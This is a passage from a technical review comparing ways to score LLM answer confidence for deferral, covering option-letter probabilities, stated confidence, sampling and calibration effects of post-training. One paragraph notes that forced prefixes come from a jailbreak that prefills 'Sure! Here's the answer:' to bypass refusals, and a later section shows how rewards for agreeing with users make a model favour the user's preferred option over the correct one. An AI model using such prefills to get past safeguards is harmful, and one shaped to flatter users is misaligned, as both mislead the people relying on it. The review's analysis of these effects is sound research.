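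The table shows MMLU results for models instructed to answer with only a single letter. The Gemma figures come from *Look at the Text* and the rest from *My Answer is C*.

| Model | Letter and written answer differ (%) | Accuracy of most probable letter (%) | Accuracy of written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
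| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |

Gemma 7B is the most extreme case. Its written answers were right about half the time, but its most probable letters did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Refusals caused part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused about half of the survey questions. It also refused all 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios, but the letter probabilities gave an answer to each one. A review system that used only those probabilities would have missed these refusals. *My Answer is C* also found many mismatches on the survey questions that didn't involve refusals. Telling the models to start with a single letter, instead of just asking them to select an option, reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but didn't eliminate it.

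*Look at the Text* also tested how much the answers changed when the researchers added typos, swapped words or reordered the options. They measured the entropy of the answers across the altered versions, which is 0 if the answer never changes. With typos, Llama 2 7B's entropy was .63 for its most probable letters and .40 for its written answers. With reordered options, the figures were 1.04 and .68. For Mistral 7B, whose letters usually matched its written answers, the two were about equally stable.

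Neither paper tested whether the letter probabilities rank errors, so neither directly contradicts Plaut and colleagues. The mismatch affects deferral differently depending on which answer the system uses. If it acts on the written reply but takes its confidence from the first token, about half of Llama 2 7B's scores on MMLU are for a different answer from the one it wrote. If it acts on the most probable letter, the score matches the answer, but that answer is less likely to be correct than the written reply.

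### How conversational training causes the mismatch

A base model that reads an exam question ending in "Answer:" is likely to continue with a letter, because exam pages usually do. Instruction tuning trains the model on helpful replies, many of which open with phrases such as "Sure!" or "Based on the information provided". This moves probability at the first position from the letters to those openings. Safety training also moves probability from the letters to the first words of a refusal. Few of the training replies start with a bare letter, so training probably does little to keep the ratio of A's probability to B's at that position consistent with the answer the model gives a sentence later.

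Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's preference for certain openings. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) studied models that write out solutions to maths problems. In the usual training method, a program checks the final answer, and every token in the solution gets the same credit, even an opening word such as "First" or "Let". The probability of the most probable opening token rose steadily during training, although it had very little to do with correctness. For Qwen2.5 7B, the most probable opening token had an average probability of .653 and the twentieth had about .00001. The model got 87.7% of the problems right when it was made to start with the most probable token and 85.4% when it was made to start with the twentieth.

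They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model. The tuned version put nearly all its probability on one opening token, while the base version spread its probability more widely. This doesn't test the mismatch directly, because these tokens aren't option letters, but it suggests that in recent models, too, the first token of a free-form reply mainly reflects style.

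### Strict formats, forced prefixes and later tokens

Defenders of option probabilities can respond that the mismatch comes from reading them at the wrong position in the model's reply. Plaut and colleagues read the letter's probability wherever the letter appeared, so their scores applied to the answers the models wrote. They scored a reply with no letter as zero, so a review system built this way would send most refusals to a person.

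Reading a later token works less well if the position is fixed in advance. *Look at the Text* used the second token for Llama 2, which starts its replies with a space, and the third for Gemma, which usually starts with "Answer:". This made the results only slightly more stable, and the written answers remained more robust. Searching for the letter avoids guessing its position, but if the model reasons before answering, the letter's probability may mostly reflect that reasoning.

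Asking for a strict format doesn't always help. When Cappelletti and colleagues told models to answer only with one of the options, the MMLU accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's most probable letter rose from 33.9% to 70.2%, but Mistral Nemo 12B's fell from 65.1% to 58.1%. They got more reliable results with a forced prefix, where they wrote the start of the reply themselves ("Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:") and read the probabilities of the next token. The table shows how often the most probable token on MMLU was then a valid letter, and how accurate the most probable letter was.

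| Model | Valid letter, without → with prefix (%) | Accuracy, without → with prefix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 → 99.3 | 63.1 → 68.4 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9 → 97.0 | 68.9 → 69.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6 → 61.9 | 65.1 → 66.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7 → 41.2 | 76.4 → 79.7 |

With the prefix, Llama's most probable token was almost always a letter, but Phi-4's was still not a letter on more than half of the questions. The prefix also improved calibration on MMLU for all four models. By one measure, where lower is better, Llama's score fell from .206 to .129. The researchers didn't report AUROCs, so it is unclear whether the prefix also makes the probabilities better at distinguishing correct answers from errors.

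Forcing a prefix to fix the mismatch can suppress refusals, which is a serious drawback for deferral because a case the model would have refused is often one that a person should see. The method comes from an attack on safety training, in which someone starts the model's reply with a phrase like "Sure! Here's the answer:" to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. A developer could also let the model reply freely and check for refusals, but this takes a second call. A prefix also can't add a missing answer to the list.

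Developers can also block every token except the options. At the first position, this gives the same probabilities as renormalizing, so it also hides refusals and missing answers. Alternatively, they can make the model fill in an answer field in a fixed data format. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared these methods by having models predict how individual people had answered political surveys. They varied the order of the options and whether the options had letters, then measured how well the answers agreed on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was .27 with ordinary first-token probabilities, .32 with the prefix "My answer is", .53 with blocked tokens and .74 with an answer field.

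The answer field looks promising, but in this study it gave only a choice, with no probability to compare against a threshold. A developer could read the token probabilities inside the field, though the researchers didn't test how well those would rank answers by likelihood of error. They also warn that their results may not carry over from surveys to benchmarks.

The study, which included Qwen 3 with reasoning switched on, shows that first-token problems persisted in some 2025 models. Methods based on token probabilities were especially likely to give invalid answers with reasoning models, even though the researchers read the first token after the reasoning. The problems were smaller in larger models, where these methods could be as accurate as the others.

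Whether a letter's probability is usable depends on the model and on how the developer asks for the answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats response probabilities as an indirect measurement and counts the instructions, layout and permitted answers as part of the measuring procedure. A threshold chosen for one prompt and output format therefore needs retesting when either changes.

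## The view that the model should be asked or sampled instead

A developer who doubts that an option letter's probability measures correctness can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, or run the model several times and check whether the answer changes. Both methods need only the model's text, so they work with almost any model and with answers longer than a letter. Comparisons since 2023 have had mixed results on whether these methods find errors better than option-token probabilities do.

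### Stated confidence, self-judgement and repeated samples

Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes out with its answer. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked the model for only its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. In other versions, the model gave two or four guesses with a probability for each, or chose from phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely". The researchers converted these phrases into numbers using a survey of 123 people.

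In the second method, which Kadavath and colleagues described in 2022, the model judges its own answer. It receives a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options for judging that answer, (A) True and (B) False. The probability of "True" is the confidence score. This score is itself an option-token probability, so a preference for one letter can distort it too. Its advantage over the original letters' probabilities is that the scores for different answers don't have to add up to 1. If a customer writes that a heater caught fire and the only options are billing, delivery and returns, the model can give all three a low score.

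To measure sampling agreement, a developer asks the model the same question several times, and the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. If eight of ten answers are B, the confidence in B is .8. When the answer is a single letter, this mostly estimates a number that the developer could have read directly. In the running example, the renormalized probability of A is .675, and the share of As in ten samples would typically be off by about .15. With four samples, an answer with a probability of .9 comes up all four times in about two-thirds of cases, and the method then can't distinguish it from an answer with a probability of .99. Sampling can add information when the model writes something before its answer that varies between runs, such as reasoning.

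### The case for asking

Tian and colleagues asked models to state their confidence because many of the chat models widely used in 2023 didn't give access to token probabilities. They also suspected that training on human feedback had made those probabilities overconfident. They tested five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on questions that required short written answers, and found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than what they called the model's conditional probability. On trivia questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was .024 for stated confidence and .078 for conditional probability. Asking for several guesses often helped. For GPT-3.5 on science questions, the ECE fell from .234 with one guess to .065 with four.

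The researchers estimated the conditional probability in these results from ten samples, as the share that agreed with the most common answer, rather than from token probabilities. Their paper therefore shows that stated confidence was often better calibrated than sampling agreement, but it doesn't show how stated confidence compares with token probabilities.

The gains were also less consistent for ranking. Tian and colleagues measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. GPT-4's single-guess stated confidence did slightly worse than sampling agreement on trivia (.937 against .950), slightly better on science (.843 against .820) and much better on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions (.622 against .462). Claude 1's stated confidence did worse on all three. The self-judged truth probability, which they tested only on GPT-3.5, did worse than sampling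 agreement on all three sets.

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) divided the methods into three parts that can be mixed: a prompt that asks for confidence, a way to sample several replies, and a rule for combining them. They found that no technique consistently did better than the others, and that all of them struggled on tasks requiring professional knowledge.

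The argument from access still applies to some newer models. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, could not get token probabilities for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite through their interfaces. They asked the models about little-known facts and used stated confidence to decide which answers to withhold. With a threshold that let GPT-5 mini answer 56% of the questions, 32% of those answers were wrong, compared with 53% when the model answered nearly everything. The threshold withheld 66% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. Choosing the same number of answers at random would have withheld about 44% of each, so stated confidence did help separate wrong answers from right ones.

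### Nine models on medical exam questions

The strongest evidence against relying on stated confidence comes from medicine. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. The prompt asked for a letter and a confidence level from 0 to 100 in a fixed sentence format. The researchers took the stated confidence and the letter's unrenormalized probability from the same reply, so both scores referred to the same answer.

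The paper's abstract gives AUROCs of .71 to .87 for the letter's probability and .52 to .68 for stated confidence. The table covers four of the models and uses the paper's detailed results, which differ from the abstract's figures by up to .02. Each pair lists stated confidence first and the letter's probability second. The last two columns show what would happen if the system deferred every answer that scored below the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

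| Model | AUROC | Errors caught (%) | Right answers deferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .52 / .70 | 9 / 63 | 5 / 34 |
| Phi-3-Mini | .51 / .71 | 48 / 88 | 45 / 56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .58 / .84 | 28 / 90 | 10 / 34 |
| GPT-4o | .70 / .87 | 74 / 87 | 34 / 21 |

GPT-4o, which answered 89% of the questions correctly, had the best stated confidence of the nine models. A system that used this stated confidence would still defer about 38 of every 100 questions and get about 5% of the rest wrong. If it used the probability of the answer letter instead, it would defer only 28 and get 2% of the rest wrong. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same questions they used for testing, so both measures would probably do somewhat worse on new questions.

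Stated confidence did badly because it hardly varied. The median ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, and the models mostly gave multiples of five. The letters' probabilities were also very high, but the small differences between them were informative. For four of the nine models, the best threshold rounded to 100%, so rounding to two decimals, as Jev does, could remove much of the letters' advantage.

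The result was similar in other languages, but the option letters' probabilities were not always a good confidence signal. On questions from mainland China's medical exam, their AUROCs were only .56 for Phi-3-Mini and .59 for Llama 3.1 8B. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Five methods on four classification tasks

Stated confidence did better in a comparison closer to the routing and moderation work described earlier. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) used Qwen3-32B for four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews with two classes, doing the same with five classes, sorting questions into ten topics, and deciding how well a product matched a shopper's search.

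They compared five existing methods with a hybrid of their own. In the first, the model stated a single confidence from 0 to 100. In the two-guess method, it gave its two most likely labels with a confidence for each, and the researchers used the higher confidence. The third method, sampling agreement, measured how much four samples agreed, and the fourth averaged the stated confidence over four samples. The fifth used the label's token probability.

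The table gives averages over the four tasks. AUARC is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share that the system rejects. This curve uses accuracy and rejection where the risk-coverage curve uses error and coverage, so a higher AUARC is better. The "Cost" column gives the number of tokens the model reads and writes, relative to asking only for a label.

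| Method | AUROC | ECE | AUARC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random score | .482 | .223 | .652 | 1.0 |
| Label's token probability | .623 | .283 | .723 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | .661 | .235 | .713 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | .689 | .202 | .734 | 2.3 |
| Sampling agreement | .573 | .296 | .683 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence, mean of four samples | .678 | .238 | .734 | 6.8 |
| Hybrid | .670 | .234 | .736 | 1.7 |

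None of the methods ranked errors very well. The random score also had a lower ECE than every method except two guesses.

Asking for two guesses gave the best AUROC and ECE, and took about a third of the computation needed to average four stated values. Sampling agreement did worst, as expected, because it only roughly estimates a probability that was available directly. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar, although its interface gave no token probabilities to compare. Its AUROC was .710 with two guesses and .579 with sampling agreement.

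Merdjanovska and colleagues may have made the label's token probability a weaker confidence signal by the way they calculated it. Their labels were words, and when a label had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' log-probabilities. This makes longer labels look more certain. If the model gives .5 to the first token of a four-token topic label and is then certain of the other three, the label scores .84, while a one-token label with a probability of .5 scores .5. Using a single letter for each class would avoid this problem, so the test doesn't show that stated confidence would beat a letter's probability on the same tasks.

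### Few stated values, few thresholds

On the two-class film reviews, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its answers had exactly 95. Because a threshold can't separate answers with the same score, there were very few thresholds to choose from. One rejected 23.6% of the reviews, with 97.9% accuracy on the rest, and the next rejected 39.7%, with 98.7% accuracy. A developer who wanted at least 98% accuracy would have to use the second and send a person 16 more of every 100 reviews. Any threshold above 95 would send a person more than half of the reviews.

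These gaps also affect how the methods score, because researchers calculating the AUARC have to decide what happens between two thresholds. Some earlier papers drew a straight line between the points, while Merdjanovska and colleagues held accuracy constant until the next real threshold. Sampling agreement had the best AUARC of the five existing methods with straight lines (.808) but the worst with steps (.683). The label's token probability had .723 either way because it takes many different values.

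Straight lines are especially misleading at the end of the curve. By convention, accuracy counts as 100% when the system rejects everything. If 80% of the answers share the top score and 70% of those are right, a straight line shows accuracy rising from 70% to 100% as the system rejects more of them, although no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong.

A developer can partly fill the gaps by deferring some of the tied cases at random. The percentages for the film reviews imply that 140 reviews lay between the two thresholds and that seven of them were wrong. Deferring about 24 of these at random would bring the expected accuracy to 98% while deferring about 26% of all the reviews instead of 39.7%. But some organizations may find it hard to defend choosing at random which of two equally doubtful cases a human checks. Random selection also helps less at the top of the scale, where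 so many answers are tied.

### Weighting the stated digits by their probabilities

The hybrid in the table gets finer values from the same stated number. When a model writes "95", it also gives a probability to every other digit it could have written in each position. Merdjanovska and colleagues calculate the expected value of the two digits:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(first digit = d) + Σ d × P(second digit = d)

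Each sum runs over the digits from 0 to 9. Suppose the model's probabilities for the first digit are .8 for 9 and .2 for 8, and its probabilities for the second digit are .9 for 5 and .1 for 0. The first sum is 88 and the second is 4.5, so the confidence is 92.5 instead of 95. The formula is an approximation because the probabilities for the second digit depend on which first digit the model wrote. An exact calculation would need another run of the model for each alternative first digit.

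The method produced 630 different values on the two-class reviews, compared with eight for plain stated confidence. Reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting 28.1% of the reviews, down from 39.7% but no better than the random deferral described above. Across the four tasks, the hybrid raised the AUARC from .713 to .736 but the AUROC only from .661 to .670. Stepped curves penalize tied scores more heavily than the AUROC does, so much of the gain probably came from having more thresholds and relatively little from better ranking.

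The hybrid needs access to token probabilities, so developers can't use it when asking the model is their only option. It also relies on the model writing each digit as a separate token, which not every model does.

### The same answers after different prompts

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from where researchers measure the token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open chat models and four question sets. Each model wrote a short answer and a stated confidence. The researchers then kept the answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and calculated the answer's token probability after different prompts. For answers of several tokens, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

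Mean token confidence was .149 when the answer followed a plain question and "Answer:", and .732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, which asked for a short guess and a probability. The average AUROC of token confidence also rose, from .568 to .757, while that of stated confidence stayed at .702 because the stated numbers were the same. On average, stated confidence therefore did better than token confidence with the plain question but worse with the original prompt. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the prompt changed which measure had the higher AUROC, and chance could not easily explain the change.

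Most of the improvement in ranking came from telling the model to give only a short guess. In one comparison, this instruction alone raised the AUROC from .549 to .722. Asking for a probability as well made little difference to the ranking. The instruction probably helped because chat models tend to open with a sentence unless told otherwise, a habit that critics of first-token probabilities point to.

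Kim and Kang also used a multiple-choice format for two of the question sets, and the choice of prompt mattered much less there. The gap in AUROC between the two scores changed by .043 on average, and the prompt never changed which score had the higher AUROC. But both multiple-choice prompts told the model to give only a letter, and they differed mainly in whether they asked for a probability. For free-text answers, the change was also only .050 when both prompts asked for a short answer. The stability may come more from the clear instruction than from the fixed options.

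Qwen3.5-9B was an exception. Its multiple-choice AUROC shifted by .173 on one question set and .122 on the other, while the shift for the other four models never exceeded .05. A developer can't assume that a model's letter probabilities will be stable just because those of similar models are.

### Carrying a threshold from one prompt to another

A system with a threshold of .7, chosen from scores read after the original free-text prompt, would defer nearly everything if it scored the same answers after the plain question, where the average score was .149. Correcting the scores doesn't solve this if the correction also comes from the other prompt. Kim and Kang fitted a curve that converted token confidence into a probability of being right, then applied it to scores from a different prompt. They measured the results by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence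 and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). With one common method of fitting, the curve gave Brier scores of .170 to .196 on the prompt it was made for and about .32 on the other, which is worse than the .25 from always reporting a confidence of .5.

Adding only a request for a probability to a free-text prompt raised the mean token confidence from .663 to .732 but hardly changed the ranking. A developer who starts asking for stated confidence alongside the answer may therefore need a new threshold for the token probability, even if the answers stay the same.

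The threshold also depends on where the answer came from. After the confidence prompt, the models' scores averaged .187 lower for answers they had given under another prompt than for answers they had given under the confidence prompt. A system that uses one model to check another's answers would need labelled examples of those answers to set its threshold.

Stated confidence isn't a safe substitute in such a system. Kim and Kang supplied the models with answers and asked only for a confidence level. Confidence was just .056 higher for the correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of pairs it was lower. Wording had a larger effect than correctness. On trivia questions, confidence was .114 higher on average for the standard form of a correct answer than for another accepted form of the same answer.

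### Where each score ranks errors better

When a prompt clearly asks for a letter and the model answers an exam question with one, the letter's probability has usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence. The same was true of questions about images in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, where the letter's probability had the higher AUROC for all seven models on three general benchmarks. The largest difference was for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the ConBench benchmark, where the AUROC was .86 for the letter's probability and .36 for stated confidence. The model's stated confidence there tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

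The results reversed for four open models on MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions from many disciplines. The AUROCs of the letters' probabilities ranged from .32 to .57, compared with .58 to .78 for stated confidence. The .32 is too far below .5 for the probabilities to be merely uninformative, and may reflect something systematic such as a preference for certain letters. GPT-4o's letter probabilities still had an AUROC of .71 on the same questions. Given the open models' results, a developer whose cases are much harder than ordinary exam questions should test stated confidence, even if the letters' probabilities did well on a public benchmark.

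Stated confidence also has an advantage when the answer is a word or phrase of varying length, or when the model reasons first. In the test by Merdjanovska and colleagues, the label's token probability had an AUROC of only .529 with reasoning switched on, while stated confidence stayed at .659. Sampling agreement is hardest to justify when the model gives a one-letter answer without reasoning, unless the vendor withholds the probabilities and the model's stated confidence is a poor signal.

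### Whether the scores add information to one another

Using both stated confidence and token probability is only worthwhile if stated confidence is more than a rounded version of the probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. This study is separate from the abstention experiments by the same lead researcher. The model answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. A combination of six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the model's internal activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38%.

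The researchers also showed that these activations affected the rating. Copying the activations from a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Changing the activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, did not. Gemma therefore seems to form a separate assessment once it has written its answer, and that assessment could reveal errors that the token probabilities don't.

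But a score can differ from the token probability without being useful, since the difference may be noise. In this study, stated confidence had an AUROC of .71 and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had .75. These similar values don't show whether the two scores miss the same errors. One way to find out is to combine the scores and see whether the ranking improves.

*Instinct vs. Reflection* combined the letter's probability and the stated confidence in a formula fitted on labelled questions. The formula also used how closely the two agreed, the gap between the top two letters, and the entropy. Calibration improved greatly. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's ECE fell to .077, from .284 for the letter's probability and .217 for stated confidence. However, fitting either score alone to labelled answers could also have reduced its ECE, so the improvement isn't evidence that the scores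 complement each other.

The AUROCs are more informative, and they hardly improved. In 18 comparisons covering six models and three benchmarks, the combined score did better than the better of the two original scores nine times and worse nine times. The largest gain was .044 and the largest loss .045. Merdjanovska and colleagues' hybrid doesn't answer the question either, because it combines stated confidence with the probabilities of the digits that express it and leaves out the probability of the answer.

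## Whether post-training erases the information or rescales it

Almost all the scores compared so far came from chat models, which developers make by further training a base model. This post-training usually starts with instruction tuning and often continues with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises the probability of replies that people prefer.

The effect of post-training on deferral depends on how it changes the option-token probabilities. If it only rescales them, the doubtful cases still have the lowest scores, and a developer can choose a new threshold. If it gives reliable and unreliable answers the same score, or puts them in the wrong order, it has erased information that no new threshold can recover. The ECE can rise sharply either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires a measure of ranking, which many studies of post-training don't report.

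### Base models and chat models in 2022 and 2023

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on questions from BIG Bench (a large collection of language tasks), MMLU and three other sets. They labeled the answer options with letters and read the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, and worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further. The researchers considered it crucial for the model to see the options before answering, so that different wordings of the same answer don't compete for probability.

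Accuracy and calibration both got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". If the replaced option had been the right one, the list no longer contained a specific right answer. The largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, even after 20 worked examples. So even in a base model, good calibration on lists that contain a specific right answer doesn't carry over to lists that don't.

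Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick test on an RLHF model trained from the same base models. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing all the logits by 2.5 largely fixed them on three evaluations. This suggests that RLHF had rescaled the logits by a similar amount on each task. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that this correction couldn't repair.

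OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the four answer letters against how often that letter was right, before and after post-training, on a subset of MMLU. The base model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The base model and the RLHF model were equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice parts of various exams, so the model probably hadn't lost much knowledge. But calibration plots don't show whether the ranking of right and wrong answers also got worse.

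Miscalibration differs greatly between models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions with an average probability of .96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Developers can rarely look up such figures for newer models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine later releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

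### How training on a reward sharpens the probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's starting probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose a question has several options with starting probabilities qᵢ and rewards rᵢ. Training then looks for the new probabilities pᵢ that maximize

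Σ pᵢ rᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and log is the natural logarithm. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another can't improve the total. This requires rᵢ − β log(pᵢ / qᵢ) to be the same for every option, which gives

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Σ qⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model, starts from the same formula.

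In a made-up example, two options start with probabilities of .60 and .40, which are also their chances of being right. The reward equals each option's chance of being right, and β is .1. The reward on any single question might be 1 or 0, but if the model can't tell similar questions apart, training depends on the average reward across them. Training multiplies the starting odds of .60/.40 = 1.5 by exp(.20/.1), or about 7.4. The odds become about 11 to 1, and the first option's probability rises to .92, although its chance of being right is still 60%.

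The cases keep their order in this illustration. An option that starts at .90 ends at .99996, still above the one that started at .60. But an option that starts at .99 ends at .9999994, so rounding its final probability and that of the .90 option to two decimals would erase a difference that training had only rescaled.

### What a single temperature can undo

Kadavath and colleagues corrected the probabilities with temperature scaling, using a temperature of 2.5. Developers usually choose the temperature that minimizes the average of −log p(right answer) over a calibration set. Because this fits only one number, it needs far fewer labelled cases than retraining the model.

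With two options, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by the temperature. In the illustration, training raised the log-odds from .405 to 2.405, so a temperature of 5.93 brings the probability back from .92 to .60. The table applies the same temperature to other cases.

| Starting probability | After training on the reward | After dividing the logits by 5.93 |
|---|---|---|
| .60 | .92 | .60 |
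| .75 | .998 | .74 |
| .90 | .99996 | .85 |
| .99 | .9999994 | .92 |

Temperature scaling only partly corrects the probabilities because it divides all the log odds by the same number, while training added a different amount in each case. If an error is ten times as bad as having a person review the answer, the system should act on any answer with more than a 90% chance of being right. But after temperature scaling, an answer with a 95% chance of being right would score only .88 and go to a person. Choosing the threshold directly on labelled cases would avoid this problem, since the scores still rank the answers in the same order.

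In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed this kind of unevenness by predicting a separate temperature for each token. They reported that this improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Because different cases get different temperatures, the method can also change how they rank by confidence.

### When the reward follows agreement or style

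The order survived in the illustration because the reward rose with the chance of being right. Suppose instead that the reward is .3 for whichever option the user seems to favour and 0 for the other, with β still at .1. If the user favours an option that starts at .60, its probability rises to .97. An option that starts at .90 stays there when the user has expressed no opinion. The less reliable answer now has the higher score, and no single temperature can reverse that. If the user favours an option that starts at .10, it rises to .69 and becomes the model's answer. To undo the change, one would need to know which option, if any, each user favoured.

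A reward can also depend on how an answer is phrased. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how an open reward model, built by the OpenAssistant project, scored different expressions of certainty. Plain answers scored an average of 4.03, and answers expressing doubt scored −1.86. Such a reward would not favor A over B when both are bare letters. It could, however, lower the probability of an option such as "unsure" or "ask a human" if training treats choosing it as hedging.

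### Instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and the chat format

Instruction-tuned models often begin their answers with a phrase instead of an option letter, so the poor calibration could come from the conversational format alone. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They ran each base model on MMLU with a plain prompt, then ran its post-trained version, first with the same prompt and then with its chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's.

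The average ECE was .062 for the base models, .193 after post-training and .220 with the chat template. Most of the increase therefore came from post-training. The increase ranged from .05 for Llama 3.1 70B to .36 for Gemma 3 4B. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) also concluded that post-training changes the uncertainty about the answer itself.

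Studies that separate the stages of post-training disagree about which stage harms calibration most. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly and that RLHF afterwards had little further effect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the base and instruction-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but the version trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated. That comparison grouped free-text answers by meaning, so it doesn't directly test option-letter probabilities.

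The explanation in *Trained on Tokens* is that instruction tuning uses a proper loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Training on a reward doesn't have this property, as the illustration with .60 and .92 shows. But a proper loss only favours matching the frequencies in the training data, so calibration can still suffer on questions unlike the training examples. This may explain the 2023 result, since that study also found that synthetic instructions with an unrepresentative distribution did more harm.

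More recent results show that both stages contribute. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared the versions of Tülu 3 that its developers released from each stage of training. Instruction tuning alone raised confident errors from 63 to 258 (0.28% to 1.16%). The first token's probabilities became more concentrated at every later stage.

### Whether the ranking also gets worse

The best evidence that post-training can erase information comes from Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE of Llama 70B's log-probabilities and the area under its accuracy-coverage curve. But that area depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so it may have dropped partly because the RLHF model got more questions wrong.

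A result in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points towards rescaling. The paper tested three post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, before and after correcting each with a single temperature. The last version had also undergone reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answers.

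| Post-training | ECE, before → after correction | Brier score, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | .149 → .046 | .237 → .213 |
| Instruction tuning and DPO | .251 → .054 | .282 → .212 |
| Instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR | .252 → .060 | .282 → .212 |

The Brier score gets worse both when confidence is miscalibrated and when it separates right from wrong answers poorly. DPO made the score much worse, but after the correction the three versions scored almost the same. If they were about equally accurate, DPO and RLVR mostly rescaled the information left after instruction tuning. The comparison doesn't include the base model, so it can't show whether instruction tuning had already erased some of it.

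*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) measured ranking directly after training Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, in three ways on the same data from seven benchmarks. The average AUROC was .879 after supervised fine-tuning (training on given answers), .809 after more reinforcement learning and .785 after DPO. More reinforcement learning left the AUROC roughly unchanged, so its gap with supervised fine-tuning comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning improving the ranking. The earlier reinforcement learning therefore hadn't permanently prevented a good ranking, although the labelled data may have taught the model something new instead of recovering what it had lost.

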